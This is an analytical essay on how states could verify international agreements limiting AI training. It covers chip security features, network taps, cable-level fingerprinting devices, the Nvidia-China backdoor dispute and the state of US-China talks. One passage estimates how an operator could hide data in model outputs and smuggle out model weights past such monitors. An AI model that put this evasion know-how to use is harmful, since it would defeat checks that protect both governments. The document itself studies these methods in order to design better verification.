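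Slow connections are attractive because they reveal little. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange huge amounts of data, while answering questions only requires sending out text. A group of 128 chips with fast connections to each other and slow connections to everything else could still serve customers, but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. For the declaration agreement, a country could accept such limits at sites where it says it does no large-scale training. Its training sites would still need some other check.

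Scher and Thiergart say most of the approaches they cover need years of research before anyone could use them. They remain hopeful because physical access can often replace missing technology. If a chip's location can't yet be verified remotely, an inspector can go and look. But inspections protect secrets less well than the technology was supposed to. An inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips also sees how the operator cools, connects and guards them.

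### Six chances to catch a violation

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. A verifier has to confirm that models and their outputs came from the declared work, that this work follows the rules, that known data centres aren't doing anything undeclared, and that there are no hidden data centres. An agreement that only requires declarations depends mainly on the last two, because it doesn't restrict what a declared run may produce.

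They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do the whole job by itself.

| Layer | What it records | What it relies on | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Traces of what each chip does | The chip and everyone who helped make it | Some versions are already common, but they face severe security problems, and states may have to replace insecure chips |
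| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Taps that both sides have vetted, and a small secured cluster to analyse the data | Operators could add taps to existing chips, but the strongest versions need redesigned equipment |
| Physical sensors | Measurements such as power use, for comparison with reruns of declared work | The sensors, and a secured cluster for the reruns | Researchers still have to solve technical problems, and someone has to make and install the sensors |
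| Whistleblower programmes | Private reports from staff | Someone involved being willing to talk | Could start with little preparation |
| Interviews with staff | Answers, and inconsistencies between them | People involved being unable to lie convincingly | Could start with little preparation |
| National intelligence | Whatever each country's agencies can collect | Each country's own agencies | Already in use, but third parties can't easily check the findings |

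The raw records from the taps and sensors would go to small computing clusters that both sides had physically secured. The clusters would analyse the records confidentially, so the verifier wouldn't have to see a company's models, data or code.

Several of the layers are weaker than the table suggests. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around some of them, including the two that use taps and sensors, until research has advanced considerably. Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power sensors on their own put only a weak limit on how much computation an operator could hide.

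Using many layers helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each layer has a 50% chance of catching a hidden run. If all six are independent, the chance that at least one catches it is about 98%. But the taps and the sensors both depend on secured clusters, and a small, loyal team could defeat both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. If the three hardware layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, the chance would be only 75%.

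Each layer also adds another way for secrets to leak, as does running one test on enclaves from several makers. If six layers each had an independent 10% chance of leaking something important, the chance of at least one such leak would be 47%.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verification could expose sensitive information, slow innovation and concentrate power. They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would not affect ordinary businesses or most researchers. They also point out that a rule may be the wrong one even if compliance is perfectly verified. For example, a limit on computation might not prevent a dangerous model, because better training methods achieve more with the same number of operations. Daley adds that some models improve by spending more time on each answer, which involves no new training run to declare.

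### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Most of these methods require both sides to trust the same piece of electronics. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. They propose putting a device on every cable that connects a data centre to the outside world. The device would make hash commitments to all the data that passes, so the operator couldn't later change its account of what the cluster had sent and received.

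The process has five steps:

1. Data entering or leaving passes through the device. Every message carries technical details, such as reference numbers, that an operator could use to hide information. The device replaces these with random values and sends the messages out on a fixed schedule.
2. The device computes a fingerprint of the contents and sends only that to the verifier.
3. The operator keeps the original data for as long as the agreement requires.
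4. The verifier later picks some fingerprints, and the operator has to send the matching data to a separate, protected facility.
5. The facility reruns the computations to see whether they produce the recorded outputs. It can then check whether the work complied with the agreement, and the verifier never sees the data directly.

The verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If the operator has misreported one in a thousand, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record.

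Neither side has to trust a processor supplied by the other, because both can watch what it does. The fingerprints travel along an optical fibre, and a simple piece of glass splits the light so the operator gets an exact copy of everything the verifier receives. The operator can recompute the fingerprints and confirm that nothing else is leaving. To produce the random values, each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and they combine the two so that neither can control the result.

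This avoids the difficulty Britain and Norway had with the one module of their information barrier that inspectors couldn't examine afterwards. It still requires some trust, because the operator has to send real data to the protected facility. Cankaya and colleagues leave the design of that facility to other work. They suggest that it could use ordinary chips that nobody trusts, as long as similar devices control everything that enters and leaves, in which case both sides would be relying on the facility's walls and cables.

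The approach also can't directly stop an operator from doing undeclared work inside the data centre; it only makes it hard to get the results out. It assumes that data has no other way to leave, so someone has to monitor the building. And when the facility reruns a model, it can't always expect exactly the same answer, because of tiny rounding differences. An operator could use this leeway to hide information in the model's replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could send out 40 million hidden bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

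Making the computation exactly repeatable would close most of that gap. The Chinese company DeepSeek has released software that does this for one of its large models, reportedly with little loss of speed. The operator would also have to record details such as which software versions it used and which requests it processed together. Those records make the check stricter, but they also show how the operator runs its business.

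For a warning agreement, the timing of checks matters as much as their accuracy. A cluster that can finish a training run in 29 days could be done before a monthly check begins. Daley says that detecting a forbidden run after the model has been trained and copied provides information but comes too late to be a warning. He therefore wants checks during training, a quick way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties that increase in steps.

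So far the device exists only as a design. A software simulation handled about 39 million bits a second, while a single cable at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. But other researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, and Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration device in a few months. Security specialists would then have to try to defeat it.

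*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes a similar system that operators could quickly add to existing data centres. It relies on repeated computation, cross-checks and physical monitoring. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical, they would replace the first two.

### When a monitor looks like a back door

A chip that reports its location to a foreign government can help verify a treaty, but without a treaty the same feature looks like spyware. China and Nvidia had a dispute about this in 2025.

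On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with American limits on exports to China. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking features. It also cited American AI experts as saying that Nvidia already had the technology to track its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025) that building such features into chips would be a gift to hackers.

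China may have had commercial motives too, since it wants its companies to buy Chinese chips. But its security concern was reasonable even if Nvidia was telling the truth. A company that had built in a back door would also have denied it, so China had reason to discount the denial, as Berlin discounted the Russian warning in 1914. China couldn't have settled the matter by examining a chip either. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of chip manufacturing by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Someone could tamper with the design, the factory process or the packaging, and no software update could repair the damage.

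Reber's argument also applies to equipment that both governments have agreed to. Any feature that lets a verifier read a chip's memory or restrict its connections could be useful to anyone who takes control of that feature. The secure processor in Scher and Thiergart's survey could do both. If it could also switch off the chip, a rival that found a flaw in the processor could disable a country's AI systems at the start of a war. Baker and colleagues recommend caution with tools that can enforce rules as well as check them, for example by requiring several parties to approve any action.

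A device that only reports is easier to accept than one that can intervene, and easier still if the host can read every report. Cankaya and colleagues' design allows this, because the operator sees all the fingerprints that the verifier gets. But all the data centre's traffic has to pass through the device, so an operator would worry about it failing or being sabotaged. Soviet officials worried about a much simpler machine under the INF Treaty, and measured its X-ray images to the centimetre.

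### Whether better monitoring makes a deal easier

Many people who design these systems think the technical problems are solvable. Baker and colleagues could outline a plausible answer to every difficulty they identified. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, makes deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions and still concludes that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years, given a serious effort. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing states' or companies' secrets. Dong, writing from the Chinese side in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, says cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

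Dong is right about individual proofs, but a proof about one model's computation gives no information about a hidden cluster. The broader claims are forecasts that depend on money and political support governments have not yet committed. Scher and Thiergart explicitly assume that governments strongly want an agreement.

Daley doubts that better technology will be enough, because he thinks the obstacles reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which makes the other side less sure that the government is complying. Politicians, soldiers and officials whose support the agreement needs use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of spying. AI speeds up this cycle by helping analysts learn more from the same data and by changing how much a given amount of computation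 can achieve.

The talks on a nuclear test ban included most of these steps. American opponents of a ban stressed that a cheat might muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how well it would work depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Daley expects similar arguments over how large an undeclared training run a monitor must be able to detect, and how quickly. Some objections will identify real defects, and others will come from people who want no agreement at all.

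But such a cycle can end. The two sides would soon settle if each restriction led to a demand for access only half as large as the one before, whereas the talks would fail if the demands kept growing. Nobody has measured which case is closer to the truth for AI, and the answer probably differs between methods. As analysis improves, an inspector or an intelligence agency can learn more from the same visit, but a check that reports only an agreed yes or no can't reveal much more than that answer. The designs with the most restricted output are therefore the best response to Daley's argument, as long as they work as described.

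Daley reaches a similar view and calls the property that monitoring systems need "filterability". The monitored country should be able to confirm what a system collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on inspectors' promise to ignore what they don't need. Before a system is adopted, experts would test what it leaks when someone asks it many questions or combines its answers with other data. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but says it doesn't show whether a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. No system can limit what a country's spies learn from other sources.

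His other proposal is to test the doubts as well as the equipment, by having experts whom both sides trust try out possible ways of cheating. They would keep the dangerous details secret and publish how likely each method is to succeed. A government could then use this evidence to support a request for more access. This would help with opponents who can be persuaded, but outsiders would have to trust experts whose evidence they can't see, which is also a problem with METR's reviews of Anthropic.

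### Where the American and Chinese talks stand

The US and Chinese governments have agreed to talk about AI risks, but not to let each other check anything. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, their presidents discussed a dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China announced the dialogue as a formal outcome, while the US at first issued no matching statement.

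In July, former American officials said the talks would help the United States by showing where China was advancing and where it was vulnerable. Jeannette Chu, who once handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, asked whether Washington wanted to cut itself off from the ability "to understand [their] vulnerabilities, much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was arguing for dialogue to an American audience, but a Chinese official could read her remark as a reason to say as little as possible.

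Copying is also a concern. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the answers of another company's model. China called the accusation groundless. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that Beijing says it takes safety seriously but objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to refuse a missile freeze in 1964, when it was well behind.

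Later that month, after a summit in Washington, the two governments said they would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. They also scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no formal agreement on AI itself, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

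An incident channel requires much less trust than monitoring, because each country decides what to report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it only requires both sides to recognise that they share some vulnerabilities. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. But a country that reports a serious failure also reveals a weakness in one of its systems to its rival, so it may stay silent when a warning would be most useful. Earlier direct lines between the United States and China haven't always worked. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, American officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts.

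Shortly before the presidents met again in Shenzhen, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the November dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing a test is fairly safe, since a country can explain how it looks for dangerous abilities without revealing what it found, but a detailed test could show which dangers the country's experts take most seriously. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

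After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). It is less clear whether the planned dialogue took place. The pledge would be even harder to verify than a limit on training, because an outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program approved it. Checking it would require access to military command systems, which are among the things a state is least willing to show.

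In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare ways to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP, which describes their letter, recommends using the dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines on rapid advances in AI and to prepare ways to verify them.

On 24 November, Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint report on how the United States and China might verify claims about advanced AI. They discuss how to turn broad goals into specific, checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They say that some methods are more mature than others, and that finding arrangements both countries accept will take more research, testing and discussion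 with governments and companies. They also consider how the two countries could develop verification tools they both trust.

An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, and the treaty banning all nuclear tests later adopted many of their ideas. Daley cites this as evidence that joint testing can start before governments agree on a treaty, but says AI is moving too fast to wait two decades. He suggests short rounds of tests, which could begin unofficially or with each country working separately. Researchers can write a joint report without seeing either government's secrets, but a joint trial on a working data centre would be better evidence that the two governments are willing to be monitored.
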